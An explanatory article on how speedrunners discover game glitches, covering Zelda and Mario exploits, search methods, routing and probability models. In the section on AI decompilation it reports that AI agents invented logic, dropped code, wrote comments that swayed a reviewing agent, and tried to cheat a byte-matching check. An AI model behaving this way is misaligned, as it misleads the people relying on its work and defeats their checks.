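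An update on 1 December ended both. Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Update Patches More Speedrun Tech* (2026) explains that Nintendo had shortened the distance at which the shopkeeper responds, so players could no longer start the chain. Three days later, Sanz's *Los speedrunners de Zelda Ocarina of Time, en pie de guerra* (2026) reported that runners were already looking for another glitch.

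Gaming Reinvented argues that ordinary players would never stumble on most of these tricks. A careless player might set off the automatic-save warp, and a very unlucky one might do an actor jump, but the jump-slash and hovering tricks are too fiddly to do by accident. If that is right, these glitches were found quickly mostly because people were searching for them and knew what to try. Many had spent years on the 1998 game, and the remake shares technology with two more recent Zelda games that runners had also searched for glitches.

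### Ganondoor and Barrier Skip

The 1998 *Ocarina of Time* also had many skilled players, but it took them until 2012 to find the wrong warp that cut almost 12 minutes from its record. Runners call it Ganondoor, after the villain Ganon. When the first dungeon's boss dies, a column of light appears that normally carries Link outside. The player steps into the light but leaves through the room's door before the light takes effect. The game mixes up the two transitions and loads the final dungeon.

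Zfg set the first record with it. Other runners, including Narcissa Wright, quickly improved the route, and by mid-April 2012 the record was under 25 minutes.

Every player who has beaten the boss has had access to both the light and the door. But the light leads out of the dungeon, so players have little reason to walk back to the door, and even less to do it in the short time when the light is taking hold. A player who narrowly misses the timing also sees nothing unusual, because they leave by one exit or the other.

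People kept finding glitches in the same game after that. By January 2020, runners could make it treat save file names as instructions, which let them jump to the credits and finish in under 13 minutes. Zfg used this to bring in spaceships from *Star Fox 64* that the developers had used for testing and left in the code. Another glitch, which changes two boss fights, was found 28 years after release, according to GamesRadar+'s *After 28 years, new Zelda*.

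Barrier Skip, in *The Wind Waker*, gets the player past the magical barrier around Hyrule Castle early. The barrier normally blocks the last part of the game until the hero's sword has regained its power. Runners suspected for years that the skip was possible. Then a player did it by accident, and it took years more before anyone could reproduce it.

The accident showed that the skip was possible, but runners still didn't know how to do it deliberately. The time it took to discover the skip therefore differs by years depending on whether one counts the lucky success or the first deliberate one.

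### A crash in the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2*

The Japanese sequel to *Super Mario Bros.*, known in the West as *The Lost Levels*, was a harder game in the same style. On 13 March 2025, a casual player called LuigiSidekick was playing it on a Nintendo Switch when the game crashed in the final level, World 8-4. LuigiSidekick posted a clip on Twitter and thought no more of it.

Runners took about two weeks to notice the clip. The player had no connection with speedrunning, and The Gold Split's *Mario's Next ACE* says almost anyone would have dismissed the clip because games crash all the time. But a crash can mean that the console has tried to run something that isn't program code, and a player who controls what it runs has ACE. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) also describes crashes as a possible sign of flaws that players can use.

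On 28 March, Simplistic6502 reproduced the crash in an emulator and saw what it might lead to. By the next day, threecreepio had a tool-assisted demonstration that jumped to the ending. The runner Kosmic called the glitch "The Biggest 2D Mario speedrun discovery in years" (GamesRadar+, *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game*). On 1 April, alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues (2025) submitted a complete tool-assisted run, *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818*.

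The flaw is in how the game tracks enemies and other moving objects, which share six slots in memory. A long firebar, a rotating chain of fireballs, takes up two. If only one slot is free when the firebar appears, the game searches past the end of the list for a second and changes the first zero it finds there.

The first time this happens, it changes an unused byte and does no harm. The second time, it changes a green turtle's type number from zero to a number that matches no enemy. When the game looks up how such an enemy should behave, it starts running whatever is stored next to the record of the buttons being pressed.

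According to The Gold Split, causing a crash this way is relatively easy. Jumping to the credits requires much more. *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668* (HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player must load the firebar twice and take damage from it while in lava, with the correct buttons held on a second controller and two fireballs at exact horizontal positions. The object slots must also be full. Players still know how to do this only in World 8-4.

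Threecreepio, LeKukie and Niftski devised the first method that a human runner could carry out, and Niftski managed it in a full run about a month after the community noticed the clip.

The game was out for almost 39 years before anyone reported the crash. The clip then went unnoticed for about two weeks, and getting from the crash to the game's ending took a day or two. The crash was a partial signal, a visible sign that a search is close to a usable flaw. Unlike the accidental Barrier Skip, it came with a clip of a game that experts could rerun in an emulator while inspecting its memory.

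### ACE in the original *Super Mario Bros.*

The Gold Split thought this method was unlikely to spread to other Mario games because it depended on one game's memory layout and levels, but hesitated to rule it out. Threecreepio was confident that ACE was impossible in the original *Super Mario Bros.*, but decided to check. The team's account on TASVideos shows that this guess was nearly right.

Threecreepio chose the version that Nintendo sold on disk in Japan, which survives some errors that crash the cartridge version. In the disk version's Minus World, the glitched area beyond the wall in World 1-2, the game reads part of its own program as a list of enemies, including many copies of Bowser, the final boss. Bowser takes up two slots, just as a long firebar does, so Threecreepio could use the same flaw.

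The work began on 30 March 2025. The Minus World is under water, where Mario can't stomp on enemies and most of them never turn around, so there was no way to fill the slots correctly. From April to October, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies the game would produce, gave up, and came back several times. At the end of the year threecreepio asked others for help, and on Christmas Day four of them set up a shared chat.

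While reviewing why the glitch failed, Kosmic and threecreepio saw that it would work if one goomba, a small walking enemy, could walk to the right. Threecreepio then remembered that beetles replace goombas when a player who has finished the game plays it again, and that beetles turn to face Mario when they land. A beetle could therefore be led to Bowser to fill the last slot.

This time the flaw changed the number that records whether the player is standing, jumping or climbing. The console then read instructions from the registers of its graphics chip, small stores the chip uses while drawing the screen. Almost nobody could have predicted the result, but a developer called OnehundredthCoin had recently written emulator tests that measured how one of these registers behaves. OnehundredthCoin offered to help after hearing Kosmic say on a stream that ACE was close but impossible.

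OnehundredthCoin worked out that the console would run a single instruction, and that the height of a nearby squid determined which one. About 20 of the 256 possible values wrote to a useful place in memory. Threecreepio checked what each would do to the game and found that most were no help. Then Simplistic6502 pointed out that playing as Luigi, the second player's character, would move some of these changes along by one byte.

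One of the shifted changes damaged the part of the program that handles power-ups. The player then resets the console, starts World 3-1 and hits a block containing a mushroom. When the mushroom finishes rising, the game jumps into memory near the controller inputs. After most of a year without success, threecreepio had full control of the game within 15 minutes of testing that change.

The list of conditions is long. In the Minus World, the player must be using the disk version, have already completed the game once, and be playing as Luigi. A beetle must occupy the last free slot, Luigi must be on the ground at the right moment, and the squid must be at an exact height. The console's processor and graphics chip must also have started up in a favourable alignment, which depends on chance each time someone turns the console on. In World 3-1, the screen's scrolling and the character's position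 must both be right, and the player must have freed an enemy slot.

The alignment made the glitch hard to confirm on a real machine. The two chips can start in four alignments, one of which gives the wrong value, and consoles also differ in other small details of timing. The glitch doesn't work at all on consoles with early versions of the graphics chip. Kosmic's console has produced the ending at least three times, but the team still can't make it work every time.

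The exploit saves no time, because setting it up takes longer than finishing the game with its ordinary warps. The 2026 version was the first ACE in *Super Mario Bros.* to need only the game itself. An earlier run described on TASVideos used *Super Mario Bros. 3* to put instructions into memory, then swapped cartridges while the console was on. One reader of the team's account made a list of falsehoods speedrunners believe, which included theidea that the game was "too well studied to have ACE hiding in it".

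### What the quick and slow finds have in common

The glitches found fastest in the remake used ordinary actions such as jumping, changing items and standing in a chest. Each required one to three conditions, and Link visibly flew into the air when it worked. A player who met some of the conditions would often see something odd and know to continue. Several of these glitches also involved features that Nintendo had just added, which is where searchers looked first.

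The two glitches that took longest to find required five and ten conditions, and meeting most of them had no effect that a player could see or use. Threecreepio had nearly every requirement in place for months, but had only a list of reasons why the glitch didn't work.

The number of conditions is a poor guide by itself to how long a glitch takes to find, though. The World 4-2 wrong warp needs one and Ganondoor two, and both took longer to find than any trick in the remake. The flagpole glitch also needs only two, but one is a position that must be correct to a fraction of a pixel, and counting conditions gives that the same weight as holding a bottle.

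Ganondoor is the most instructive exception because Bottle Out of Bounds resembles it. Both depend on interrupting something the game has started, so that the unfinished event interferes with what the player does next. Players of the original took 14 years to find Ganondoor, while players of the remake found Bottle Out of Bounds in about three weeks. Much of the difference is probably that by 2026 runners knew from long experience that interrupting events was worth trying.

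The crash in the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2* is a different kind of exception, because someone found it by accident even though it involved a rare arrangement of objects. Experts had played the same level for years without encountering the crash, or at least without reporting it.

A glitch can also be known for years before anyone finds a use for it. In 2018, HappyLee found a way through a wall in World 8-4 of that game, but it reached the next pipe at exactly the same moment as the normal route. The glitch was first useful in the ACE run of 2026.

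### Why a lag in years does not measure effort

A glitch's lag includes the years when nobody was looking for it. The search for ACE in the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* took roughly a year of spare time, first from one person and then from a small team, and nobody is known to have tried in the other 39 years of its lag. In the remake, many experienced people searched at once from the first hours, so the two-day lag may include a great deal of work. They also used what they had learned from the older games.

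The dates of other ACE discoveries support the same conclusion. Challenger, a TASVideos judge, lists runs that broke *Super Mario World* in 2012, 22 years after its release, *Yoshi's Island* in 2013, after 18 years, and *Super Mario Bros. 3* in 2014, after 26 years. All three discoveries fall within about two years of each other, and Masterjun made the first two, which suggests that the timing depended more on when someone had the skills and tools than on the games. The shorter lag for *Yoshi's Island* therefore doesn't show that it was the easiest to break.

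A second cluster followed the 2025 crash. *FDS All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros. "game end glitch" in 05:09.690* (8BitPlumber, KingKappa and colleagues, 2025), submitted that December, ends another 1986 disk game early, a variant of *Super Mario Bros.* that a Japanese broadcaster had made to promote a radio programme. A run of the disk version of the original came next, and in July 2026 TASVideos (2026) published an ACE run of the Western *Super Mario Bros. 2*, which exploits a separate bug in how the game reads its controllers. Four games from the 1980s had such runs within sixteen months.

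Updates also distort the lag between release and discovery in modern games. Nintendo updated the remake after three weeks, and an update like that may remove a flaw that players would have taken ten years to find. The 1998 cartridge stays the same, so players can keep finding old glitches in it.

Hours spent searching would be a fairer measure, but hardly anyone records them. The *Super Mario Bros.* team did publish its chat logs along with the run, so someone could at least determine how many people worked on the problem, what they tried, and in which weeks.

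## How do glitch hunters search?

The *Super Mario Bros.* team found its route to ACE by inspecting the console's memory and testing ideas one by one. Other hunters have started from an accident, the slow work of building a TAS, or a trick that worked in a different game, and a few have had a program try inputs for them. Hunters who only play the game will notice flaws that show on the screen, but reading its code may reveal a flaw that no player has ever triggered.

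### Accidents on video

In 2013, the runner DOTA_Teabag was streaming *Super Mario 64* when Mario shot up through a floor onto a higher platform, according to Nintendo Life's *A rogue space particle could be responsible* (2021). This "upwarp" skipped a good part of the level, Tick Tock Clock. Upwarps usually happen when Mario jumps between a low ceiling and a higher one that he can hang from, as The Escapist explains, but this one seemed new.

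Pannenkoek2012, the Mario 64 analyst mentioned earlier, tried to recreate the upwarp and failed. On 4 August 2015, pannenkoek2012 offered $1,000 to anyone who could do it, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest reward offered for a videogame glitch*. Langley, in *A new Mario 64 glitch has been discovered*, reports that claimants had to send a file of controller inputs and a saved state to start from, rather than a video. With those, anyone could have replayed the upwarp and looked for its cause. GamesRadar's *You could get $1,000 for recreating this Mario 64 glitch* also notes that players can't study a glitch until they can repeat it.

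Nobody has managed it. Pannenkoek2012's tests suggest that a single bit changed in the number that stores Mario's height. Hackaday's *Cosmic Ray Flips Bit Assists Mario 64 Speedrunner* (2021) gives the hexadecimal values before and after as C5837800 and C4837800. As floating-point numbers, these are −4,207 and −1,051.75. The changed bit is in the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and changing it divides the height by four. Because the height is negative, this moves Mario up by about 3,155 units.

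Hackaday calls a cosmic ray the leading theory, though such a hit would be extremely unlikely. Some experienced players think a faulty console or an electrical disturbance is more plausible. They have searched the game's reconstructed code and found no way for button presses alone to cause the jump. If the hardware was at fault, the video doesn't show a flaw in the game that searching could find.

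The crash in the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2* also first happened by accident and was caught on video, but an expert could reproduce that one in an emulator as soon as runners noticed it. When a glitch has happened only once, hunters can't tell which of the many things happening at the time caused it.

### Reading memory and code

Stale reference manipulation, or SRM, is a glitch in *Ocarina of Time* that lets players overwrite parts of the game's memory. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Primer* credits its discovery to a player called GlitchesandStuff. TechSpot dates the method to October 2019, almost 21 years after the game's release.

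The glitch involves the heap, a region of memory where the game keeps the objects it has loaded and the code that controls them. The game's programmers called these objects actors. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Overview* explains that when Link picks up a pot, the game stores a reference to it, meaning the address where the pot's data begins. As Link moves, the game uses that address to update the pot's position.

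If the game unloads the pot while Link still has the reference, something else may load into the same place in memory, and the game will keep writing the pot's position and angle there. The player controls those numbers by choosing where Link stands and which way he faces. Security researchers call this kind of flaw a use-after-free.

ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Setups* divides the glitch into three steps. The player first arranges the heap, for example by breaking pots and pulling out bombs in a set order. The player then gets a stale reference, usually by sliding at high speed while holding a pot or bush. Finally, the player uses that reference to change something useful, such as what a chest contains or where a hole in the ground leads.

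Players probably couldn't do this just by watching the screen. Breaking the pots in the wrong order may overwrite something harmless, with no visible effect, or something vital, which crashes the game. To aim the glitch, players need to know what will be in each part of the heap. mzxrules, a member of the TASVideos forum, describes a tool called Spectrum that shows how *Ocarina of Time* is using its memory. This helps because the same code can load at different addresses in different attempts. For example, the address where the code for a Dodongo, a kind of lizard, starts depends on how the player has moved through the dungeon.

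Players had already seen signs that the heap was fragile. Mzxrules lists a glitch that makes the game run out of heap space, another that duplicates the barrier around the final boss, and a third in which feeding a Dodongo a bombchu (a crawling bomb) corrupts the list that tracks the heap. Hunters who knew about these had good reason to look for more glitches in the heap.

With reconstructed source code, hunters can work out what a game would do in situations that no player has yet reached. Reading the code can also give them a reason to stop looking, as it did for many who studied the upwarp.

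### Working frame by frame

TAS makers replay the same few seconds from a saved state many times to gain a few frames, and they come across a lot of odd behaviour as they do. In *Your glitch discoveries*, a thread on the TASVideos forum, members describe what they found and how. One member was trying to improve a jump in a *SpongeBob* game and found a way to keep the character's speed. The same member found a way out of bounds while trying to enter a crawlspace sooner.

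Mugg, who started the thread, describes the Game Boy game *Trip World* in detail. Another player had found a clip during the fight with a minor boss in the fourth level, and the game's community asked Mugg to look for more, to make the game interesting to speedrun again. Mugg tested the clam boss in the third level and found a clip there. Three more turned up during work on a new TAS.

Two of those clips work because an enemy can push the player's character sideways and raise its speed for a single frame, which is sometimes enough to put the character inside a wall. One frame of extra speed is easy to miss on screen, but Mugg saw it by watching the memory address that holds the character's horizontal speed.

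The same address led to another trick. Every 16th frame, the game slightly reduces the character's speed. Mugg noticed that the speed changed differently depending on how long the game had been paused, and worked out that pausing on exactly those frames prevents the reduction.

Mugg also has a general method, which is to make two things happen at once. The character might die while the player pauses the game, or touch the edge of a level while talking to someone. In *Bubble Ghost*, where the player guides a bubble from room to room, Mugg burst the bubble just as it reached an exit. The game had already updated its record of where the bubble should appear next, but the bubble was still in the old room, so it came back on the wrong side.

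This recipe suits the mistakes that games contain, because overlapping two events is a likely way to trigger time-and-state mistakes, the largest group in the study by Forward and colleagues. Glitch hunters using the recipe might have found Ganondoor, which overlaps a column of light with a door, years earlier.

Even so, luck plays a large part. Mugg lists 17 glitches and says that seven of them first appeared at least partly by chance. Accidents are more useful to someone with saved states, who can often go back a few seconds and try to repeat them. One contributor, who once saw Sonic fall to the bottom of the screen and stay there, has tried for more than a decade to repeat it without success.

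### Trying a trick from another game

Cook and colleagues note that games often share engines or parts of their code, so hunters try actions that have caused glitches in other games. Reusing a known trick saves much of the work, because the hunter already knows what to do and what success would look like.

SRM also works in *Majora's Mask*, which followed *Ocarina of Time* on the same console, and in the later 3D remakes of both games, but players had to adapt it. According to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Details*, the remake of *Majora's Mask* uses its heap for everything it loads during play, instead of just the actors. It clears the heap only when the player resets the game or a new day begins, not when Link enters a new area. This allows arrangements of memory that are impossible in the other games, but makes the useful ones considerably harder to find. Players made progress once they worked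 out how to leave a gap of a particular size in memory.

Hunters can also carry a trick from one part of a game to another. One contributor to *Your glitch discoveries* clipped through the floor in *Sonic Advance* using a machine built of pipes. Runners already knew of a similar clip that used a different device in the game. The contributor wasn't trying to copy it, though, only to enter the machine a frame sooner.

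### Letting a program try the inputs

Forward and colleagues say that glitch hunters don't typically use the automated methods that security researchers rely on, such as fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program many random or slightly altered inputs. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs would lead to each part of the code. The paper describes hunters reverse engineering games, trying to recreate glitches from isolated reports, and repeating the same actions in case something goes wrong.

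The *Super Mario 64* community is a partial exception, since some of its TAS makers use brute-force programs. These programs try many variations of the inputs for a short stretch of play and keep those that come closest to a target, such as a certain position or speed. A person normally chooses the stretch and the target, so the programs help much more with finding inputs for an existing idea than with finding a flaw that nobody suspects. Forward and colleagues seem to be right about discovery, but they leave out how much computing can go into making a suspected trick work.

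Cook and colleagues tested whether a simple automatic search could find the spike jump, the trick with *Celeste*'s spikes described earlier. They used *Celeste Tech Training*, a small game that teaches speedrunning techniques. Their program generated random input files, played each one from the start of a test level, and scored the result. It found the spike jump after a short series of runs.

The researchers had made the search much smaller by letting the program change its inputs only on every fifth frame. The game uses six buttons, so each choice has 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations. Over 30 frames the program makes six choices, which gives 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible sequences. Choosing on every frame would give 2¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁴. A random search of such a large space can succeed only if a great many sequences work, as they presumably do for the spike jump. It would be very unlikely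 to find a trick that needs one exact sequence.

The test level also contained a spike pit that the researchers already knew how to cross using a glitch called the spike jump. Cook and colleagues point out that rediscovering a known glitch is different from hunting for new ones. To find another way across, the program would have to avoid the spike jump, which is hard to specify because the same jump can be made with many different timings and useless extra inputs. They suggest rewarding only runs that finish sooner than the spike jump does, or building levels that nobody knows how to beat.

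They also built a system that steps the game forward and back one frame at a time and searches for situations it hasn't already reached. It ran on three other small games without changes to their code.

### From a glitch to a use for it

Finding a use for a glitch often takes a separate search. Mugg found that Mario can wrap around the edge of the screen in *Super Mario Land*, but the trick only became useful in a later tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), where it saved about a second.

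In *Super Mario Land 2*, players knew that a glitched pipe leads to the "garbage area", where the game displays ordinary memory as a level. Each block stands for one address, so breaking a block changes the value stored there. Andymac, who had mapped the area, kept saying that exploring it was no use. But Mugg had seen the screen flash after breaking certain blocks, and at other times the level had started to scroll or Mario had become lighter. These were partial signals that the blocks controlled something. Mugg kept testing until one address made the game finish as soon as a level started, and then found a path through the garbage area to reach it.

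SRM needed a similar second step. According to TASVideos, the fastest known route through *Ocarina of Time* had stayed the same for years after a 2015 glitch saved a little over a minute. Then, mainly through MrCheeze's work, players used SRM to achieve ACE and warp directly to the credits, and an early TAS with it took 6 minutes and 54 seconds. Kotaku Australia notes that players had originally used SRM for something else. Runners had spent four years getting the record below 17 minutes, to 16:58, and Lozoots beat that time by a wide margin with the credits warp.

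Some tricks are obviously useful, but people can't perform them. Cook and colleagues write that players labelled many *Super Mario Bros.* tricks "TAS-only" when they first found them, because the inputs had to be so precise. Some, such as the flagpole glitch and "Lightning 4-2", later became possible as runners grew more skilled or found another way to trigger them.

Other tricks depend on something that the standard equipment doesn't allow. In *Beetlejuice*, pressing opposite directions on the same frame can move the character instantly to another part of the level, past locked doors. An emulator accepts such inputs, but the console's normal controller prevents them, however much a player practices. According to TASVideos, the 2015 glitch in *Ocarina of Time* also didn't work on a real console under normal circumstances, and TAS makers needed a particular graphics plug-in for their emulator.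 Mzxrules reports that players found a way to do it on the console in the first dungeon. The method begins with buying a bean plant.

### Routing

A useful trick still has to fit into a run. In *Automating Speedrun Routing*, Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks (2021) describe routing as a graph problem. Each point in the graph is an event, such as collecting an item or beating a boss. Each arrow leads from one event to another and is weighted by the time that takes. The runner wants the fastest path from the start to the ending that passes through every event the category requires.

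Standard methods could handle much of this if the weights never changed, but in most games they do change. Many runs of *Ocarina of Time* begin with a detour to collect bombchus. The category often doesn't require them, so a planner who included only compulsory events would leave them out. But several glitches use explosives to cover long distances, so having bombchus shortens many later arrows, and the detour saves more time than it takes.

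One solution is to make each point a complete state of the game, including Link's location, his items and the time of day. The weights then stay fixed, but the number of points becomes enormous. In *Ocarina of Time* it is probably infinite, because some events can happen again and again. For example, grass that drops bombs grows back whenever the player returns to the area.

Groß and colleagues also suggest giving each arrow a second number for its difficulty. An arrow that only a TAS can follow would get a very high value. The same graph could then produce a safe route for a beginner and a much faster one for an expert.

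Lafond (2018) studied a simpler version of routing, based on the *Mega Man* games. The player must clear every stage, mostly in any order, and each stage gives the hero a new weapon that may speed up later ones. In Lafond's model, an arrow from one stage to another is weighted by the time that clearing the first saves in the second. Groß and colleagues report that Lafond proved that finding the best order is W[2]-hard, even under favourable assumptions. Most experts believe that W[2]-hard problems stay hard even when some chosen measure of the problem, called its parameter, is small.

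The result describes how the work grows as games get larger, so a small game can still be easy. Eight stages have 40,320 possible orders, which a computer can check almost instantly. With 20 stages, there are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders.

Runners therefore use methods that find a good route without proving it is the best. JaV, who races in *TrackMania Nations Forever*, turned the checkpoints of one track into a graph and removed the arrows between them that made no sense. JaV then generated routes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best solutions, and drove them to see which were realistic. This led to a better time on the leaderboard. Iškovs used a program to plan a run of *Morrowind*, a large role-playing game, in which the player must become the leader of every faction. When Groß and colleagues wrote, the category's leaderboard had one entry,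 by someone who had learned the route from Iškovs.

### A glitch that loses time on its own

In an invented game, the normal route takes 300 seconds, 120 of which the hero spends fetching the key to a gate. Players know two glitches. In the first, the hero smashes a pot in a certain way and the game still treats him as holding it. This takes 15 seconds and makes nothing else in the run faster. In the second, which takes 5 seconds, the hero hops backward against the gate and moves a few pixels into it, but the game pushes him back out.

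If the hero does the hop while the game registers him as holding the pot, the game moves him back a little further to make room for the pot. He comes out on the other side of the gate and doesn't need the key.

| Route | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No glitches | 300 | 300 seconds |
| Pot glitch only | 300 + 15 | 315 seconds |
| Hop only | 300 + 5 | 305 seconds |
| Both glitches | 300 + 15 + 5 − 120 | 200 seconds |

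Suppose a search changes one thing at a time and keeps a change only if the run gets faster. It tries the pot glitch, which adds 15 seconds, and discards it. It tries the hop, which adds 5 seconds, and discards that too. The search stops at 300 seconds, although a 200-second route exists. In general, if two glitches add *a* and *b* seconds and together open a shortcut that saves *s* seconds, using both makes the run faster whenever *s* is greater than *a* + *b*. But a step-by-step search will reject both if each one adds any time by itself.

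Glitch hunters could test pairs of known glitches. With 40 glitches there are 780 pairs, which is manageable, but there are 9,880 groups of three and over a trillion combinations of all sizes. There are even more possibilities to test because players can use the glitches in different orders and places.

Some search methods avoid this by temporarily accepting a loss. Simulated annealing, for example, sometimes keeps a slower route, especially early on, in case it leads to a better one. Iškovs's title gives this as the program's method, although Groß and colleagues describe the program as an evolutionary algorithm. Groß and colleagues also propose giving some arrows a "hidden gain", an estimate of how much an event will help later. In the invented game, the search could keep the pot glitch if someone had guessed that it might be useful beyond its immediate effect.

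Human hunters record useless glitches for much the same reason. Mugg stumbled on a glitch that shrank the hero of *Mario & Luigi: Superstar Saga*, didn't know what had happened and dismissed it. It turned up again during work on a TAS. Mugg experimented with it and found a second glitch, then a way to teleport by whole screens, and finally a skip that removes half the game. A community that kept only tricks that immediately improved the record time might have lost the shrinking glitch that led to the skip.

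### AI and the reconstruction of game code

Developers write a game as source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into machine code for the console. Decompilation means working backwards from the machine code to source code that people can read. In a matching decompilation, the new source compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original machine code. GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* names *Super Mario 64* and *Ocarina of Time* as games that fans have fully decompiled this way.

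Until recently, few games had such a reconstruction. Encounter, who runs the decompilation site decomp.dev, says a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years (quoted in Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). The main limit was usually the time of a handful of experts, according to Lewis in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*.

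AI agents began to remove that limit in late 2025. A chart described by Willison shows the share of matched code in Lewis's work on the racing game *Snowboard Kids 2* rising from 20% to 25% between early September and mid-November. Lewis then let an AI agent work through the functions, starting with the simplest, and the share reached 45% about two weeks later.

By autumn 2026, agents could rebuild most of a big commercial game. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a three-month project to rebuild a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009). In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They covered about 80% of the game, and the rebuilt version could start, show its menu and load maps.

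The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and removed logic they considered unnecessary. The reviewing agent often approved these changes because the agents that wrote the code had left comments justifying them. Heumann concluded that the team had never properly defined what counted as correct, and added an automatic check that compared each function with the original.

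Tom's Hardware reports that the agents at first tried to cheat this check. The final reconstruction included 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 in subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 for the same usage at ordinary rates.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* argues that agents do so well at this task in large part because of the byte-for-byte check, which lets them test their work repeatedly without a person to grade it. Better tools also helped, and many of the games in the news that autumn, including *GoldenEye 007* and *Halo*, already had years of human work behind them.

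The change upset many of the people who had done that work. In October 2026, Encounter announced the end of decomp.dev, which had indexed the projects and tracked their progress. Kicevski (2026) explains in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* that the site has turned off its public index and accepts no new projects, but existing projects will keep their pages. Encounter agrees that AI can speed up decompilation when people use it well. The complaint is that some people copied unfinished projects, had an AI complete them and gave little back to the volunteers.

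Speedrunners decompile games to look for flaws, as Koebler notes. Previously, they could read the source of only a few games, most of them old and very popular. If agents can reconstruct a game in months or weeks, glitch hunters can search the code of many more.

To be useful for glitch hunting, the reconstruction has to reproduce the original's mistakes. The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* exists because of the order in which the game does two ordinary things, and a programmer who corrected that order would remove the glitch. Heumann's team at first wanted to fix bugs too, but postponed this to concentrate on the original behaviour. A hunter who read the code from the first month might have missed real flaws and investigated others that the agents had introduced. A function that matches the original byte for byte avoids this problem. Functions that don't match may still behave like the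 original, but a hunter would have to test any suspected glitch in the original game.

People can have a game's code without understanding it. In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter says that decompilation was meant mainly as research into how games work, and that many people who now release AI-made PC versions don't know how the code works. More readable code may help people find more glitches, but somebody, or perhaps an AI agent, still has to notice a mistake in it and work out how a player could trigger it with a controller.

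## Why do some flaws take so much longer to find?

Suppose a searcher tries things at random, and each try has probability *p* of triggering a certain flaw. The chance of finding the flaw within *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average wait is 1/*p* tries. If one try in a thousand triggers the flaw, finding it takes 1,000 tries on average, but the wait varies widely. Of many people searching separately, about one in ten would find it within 105 tries, and about one in twenty would still be looking after 3,000. So the date of a glitch's discovery gives only a rough idea of how hard it was to find, even if we know how many people were looking.

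### Conditions, signals and saved progress

Many glitches need several things to happen at once. If a glitch has three independent conditions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being met, a single try has a one in a billion chance of meeting all three. At 10,000 tries a day, a blind search would take about 274 years on average.

Now suppose that meeting each condition produces a partial signal, such as an odd movement, and that the searcher can save the game at that moment. Meeting the first condition takes about 1,000 tries. Starting from the saved state, the searcher needs about 1,000 more for the second condition and another 1,000 for the third, so the tries add up to about 3,000 instead of multiplying.

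| Conditions that the searcher can notice and save | Average number of tries | Time at 10,000 tries a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000,000 | 274 years |
| The first only | 1,001,000 | 100 days |
| All three | 3,000 | 7 hours |

A signal is much less useful if the searcher can't return to the state that produced it. Runners saw Barrier Skip in *The Wind Waker* work once by accident, then needed years to repeat it. Saved states don't help much without a signal, because the searcher doesn't know which moment to save. TAS makers use memory viewers to get the signal and save states to return to the moment it appeared.

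Software testers have tried something similar when fuzzing programs with random inputs. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) describes a fuzzer that starts extra searches after each bug, from the state in which the bug appeared. The extra searches raised the rate of bug occurrences in 39 of 40 test settings on one benchmark. That rate can include many repeats of the same bug, but on a second benchmark a weighted rate of distinct bugs also rose in all 70 comparisons.

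### When the conditions or the tries are not independent

The conditions for a real glitch often affect each other. If meeting the first of the three conditions meant the second was met half the time, the blind search would take two million tries instead of a billion. Meeting one condition can also make another less likely, as in Ganondoor, where a player who wants one exit has no reason to use the other.

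Attempts also aren't independent of each other, because most people play to win and so repeat the same sensible actions. A million playthroughs of the same route may test little more than the first thousand did.

Knowing what kinds of action tend to break games can raise *p* itself. If it raises a hunter's chance of meeting each of the three conditions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the search takes about 1,000 tries, even with no partial signals. Players of the *Ocarina of Time* remake probably had this kind of advantage.

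A searcher who can read the code may have very different odds of finding a flaw from one who tries random inputs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) analyses a search of the Firefox browser with a language model, which led to 22 accepted vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). The searchers submitted about five reports for each one that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, accepted. Mozilla already had a system for fuzzing (testing software with random inputs), so the model may have been better suited to finding these flaws, but the figures don't show whether more fuzzing would have found them too.

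### How unevenly faults show themselves

Under the model, flaws in the same program could have very different waiting times. In 1984, Edward Adams published some of the best evidence that they do. He used reports of design errors that IBM's customers sent in from 1975 to 1980, according to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005). *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints his results for nine products. Adams sorted the faults in each product into eight classes by the average time a fault takes to cause a failure.

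The first two columns below give the results for one product. The third follows from them, because a class of faults causes failures in proportion to the number of faults in it divided by their average waiting time.

| Average time in use before a fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
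| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

The most troublesome faults cause failures about 3,000 times as often as the rarest ones. Ladkin says that even the best statistical testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. In this product, only the faults in the last two rows cause failures that often. Testers would catch the causes of two-thirds of the failures but miss 98% of the faults.

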